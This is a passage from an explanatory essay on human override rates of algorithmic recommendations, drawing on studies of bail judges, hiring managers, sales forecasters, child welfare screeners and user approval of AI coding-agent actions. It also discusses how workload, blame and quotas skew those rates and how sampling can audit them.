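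Measuring the quality of overrides requires data on outcomes, which are often missing for one of the two options. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who saw an algorithm's recommendations. As in the New York bail study, the researchers used differences between lenient and strict judges to estimate how defendants would have behaved if released. They then compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

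About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and there was some evidence that they made more use of relevant private information and overreacted less to very noticeable events. Banning overrides would improve on the decisions of most judges but lose the contribution of the best ones, and a court would need outcome data to identify them.

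In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. After the test arrived, new employees stayed in their jobs about 15% longer. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner.

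If those managers had mostly been acting on good private information, more exceptions should have led to better hires. Companies care about more than how long employees stay, but where the researchers had data on output, they found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work.

The evidence on sales forecasts is more favourable to people. In many companies, software forecasts demand for each product and planners adjust the result. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. On average, adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Downward adjustments were also much more likely to help than upward ones, probably because planners were too optimistic.

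The sizes probably differ because planners make large changes when they know something specific, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when a number just looks a little wrong. An override rate counts each change as one override, whatever its size. A company could reduce its rate and improve its forecasts by discouraging only the small changes.

People can also catch faults that nobody has told them about. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is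 good evidence of useful oversight, because the researchers could later calculate the scores the software should have shown.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, have created a new kind of override rate. An agent may ask for permission before it runs a command or edits a file, and the user approves or refuses. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO cites human approval for high-risk actions as an emerging way to control agents.

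Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. The refusal rate of about 7% is higher than the override rate in Spain or Poland, but it doesn't measure whether users refuse the dangerous actions. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user could refuse 7% of requests because she prefers a different way of doing the task and still approve every dangerous one.

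Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that refusals capture only part of how users oversee an agent. Experienced users let Claude Code act without asking for permission in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have moved from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. These are the company's own figures for one product, and they don't show which approach catches more mistakes. Stepping in afterward is also too late if an action can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

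### What moves the rate without changing judgement

An override rate also depends on how much extra work overriding takes. Suppose a reviewer needs one minute to accept a recommendation but eleven to override it, because she has to fill in a form explaining why. In an eight-hour day with 240 cases, she has 240 spare minutes, enough for 24 overrides at ten extra minutes each. That caps her override rate at 10%, however many mistakes she sees. If her employer raises the workload to 400 cases, she has only 80 spare minutes, and the cap falls to 2%, even if she judges each case as well as before.

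Penalties have a similar effect. A reviewer who wrongly overrides the model has made a visible personal mistake, but if she follows a bad recommendation, she can blame the model. If a wrong override would hurt her career ten times as much as wrongly following the model, it is in her interest to override only when she is more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure that the model is wrong. Two equally skilled reviewers could have very different override rates just because one has a more forgiving manager.

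Some evidence suggests that concern about blame affects how often people follow recommendations. Alex Albright (2023), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared Kentucky bail cases with and without an algorithmic recommendation. Lenient recommendations made judges considerably more likely to choose lenient bail in borderline cases. She argues that the recommendations reduced the blame judges would face if a released defendant committed a serious crime. If so, judges agreed with the algorithm partly because mistakes carried less personal risk, and they may have learned nothing new about the defendants.

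Fear of blame can also raise the override rate. The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper uses researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system fails. A reviewer who expects to be blamed for every harmful approval may start refusing anything that looks unusual.

Organisations could make the effort of agreeing and overriding more equal by asking reviewers for a short reason whichever way they decide, or at least for a random sample of their agreements. This would take time, and reviewers may learn to paste in a standard sentence. But asking for reasons only when they override makes agreeing the easier choice and leaves no record of why they agreed. According to Data Protection Report's summary, the ICO advised in 2019 that reviewers should be confident they won't be penalised for overriding.

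Setting a quota would be a mistaken response to a low override rate. A reviewer who overrides the 99% accurate model 80 times in 10,000 cases and is right 60 times raises accuracy to 99.4%. If her employer then requires an override rate of at least 5%, she needs another 420 overrides. She has already found the mistakes she can recognise, so she has to choose the rest more or less at random. Her override rate will rise more than sixfold, which will make her look more independent, but about two of the extra overrides will be right and 418 wrong, so accuracy will fall to about 95.2%.

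A maximum number of overrides can also do harm. If her employer allowed only 50, she would have to give up 30. Unless she could tell which of her overrides were weakest, on average more than 20 of those 30 would have been right.

### The rate as a warning sign

Despite these problems, organisations have good reasons to keep measuring override rates. The rates take almost no effort to collect, are available immediately, and can show that something needs a closer look.

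An unusually low override rate deserves attention once a reviewer has seen enough cases. The 99% accurate model has a 13% chance of making no mistakes in 200 cases, so a record of no overrides means little, since even a perfect reviewer might have had nothing to override. In 1,000 cases, the chance is about one in 23,000, so a reviewer who has still never overridden the model has almost certainly let some mistakes through, though they may have been mistakes that no one could have spotted.

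An override rate that stays the same can also be a warning. Suppose a software update damages one of the model's inputs, and the model's accuracy falls from 99% to 95%, or 500 mistakes in 10,000 cases. If reviewers still override 1% of its decisions, they are catching at most a fifth of the errors and may not have noticed the problem. Large differences between reviewers who handle similar cases are also worth investigating. If one overrides 0.1% of recommendations and another 3%, they are probably applying different standards, but the rates don't show whose standard is better.

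The next step is to look at individual decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper lists auditing and sampling among its practical approaches. An organisation could give a sample of past cases to a second reviewer who doesn't see the model's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, then compare the second reviewer's answers with outcomes where they are known. The sample should include cases in which the first reviewer agreed with the model, because checking only the overrides would show how many of them were right but not which model errors the first reviewer missed.

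Missed errors are hard to find when the model is accurate. The skilled but fallible reviewer in the table accepted 9,722 recommendations, of which 20 were wrong, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one error. The organisation will learn more by checking cases where mistakes are more likely or more serious, or by planting a few known errors, with the precautions described in the previous section. In the ICO's recruitment example, it would start with the applications that the tool marked red.
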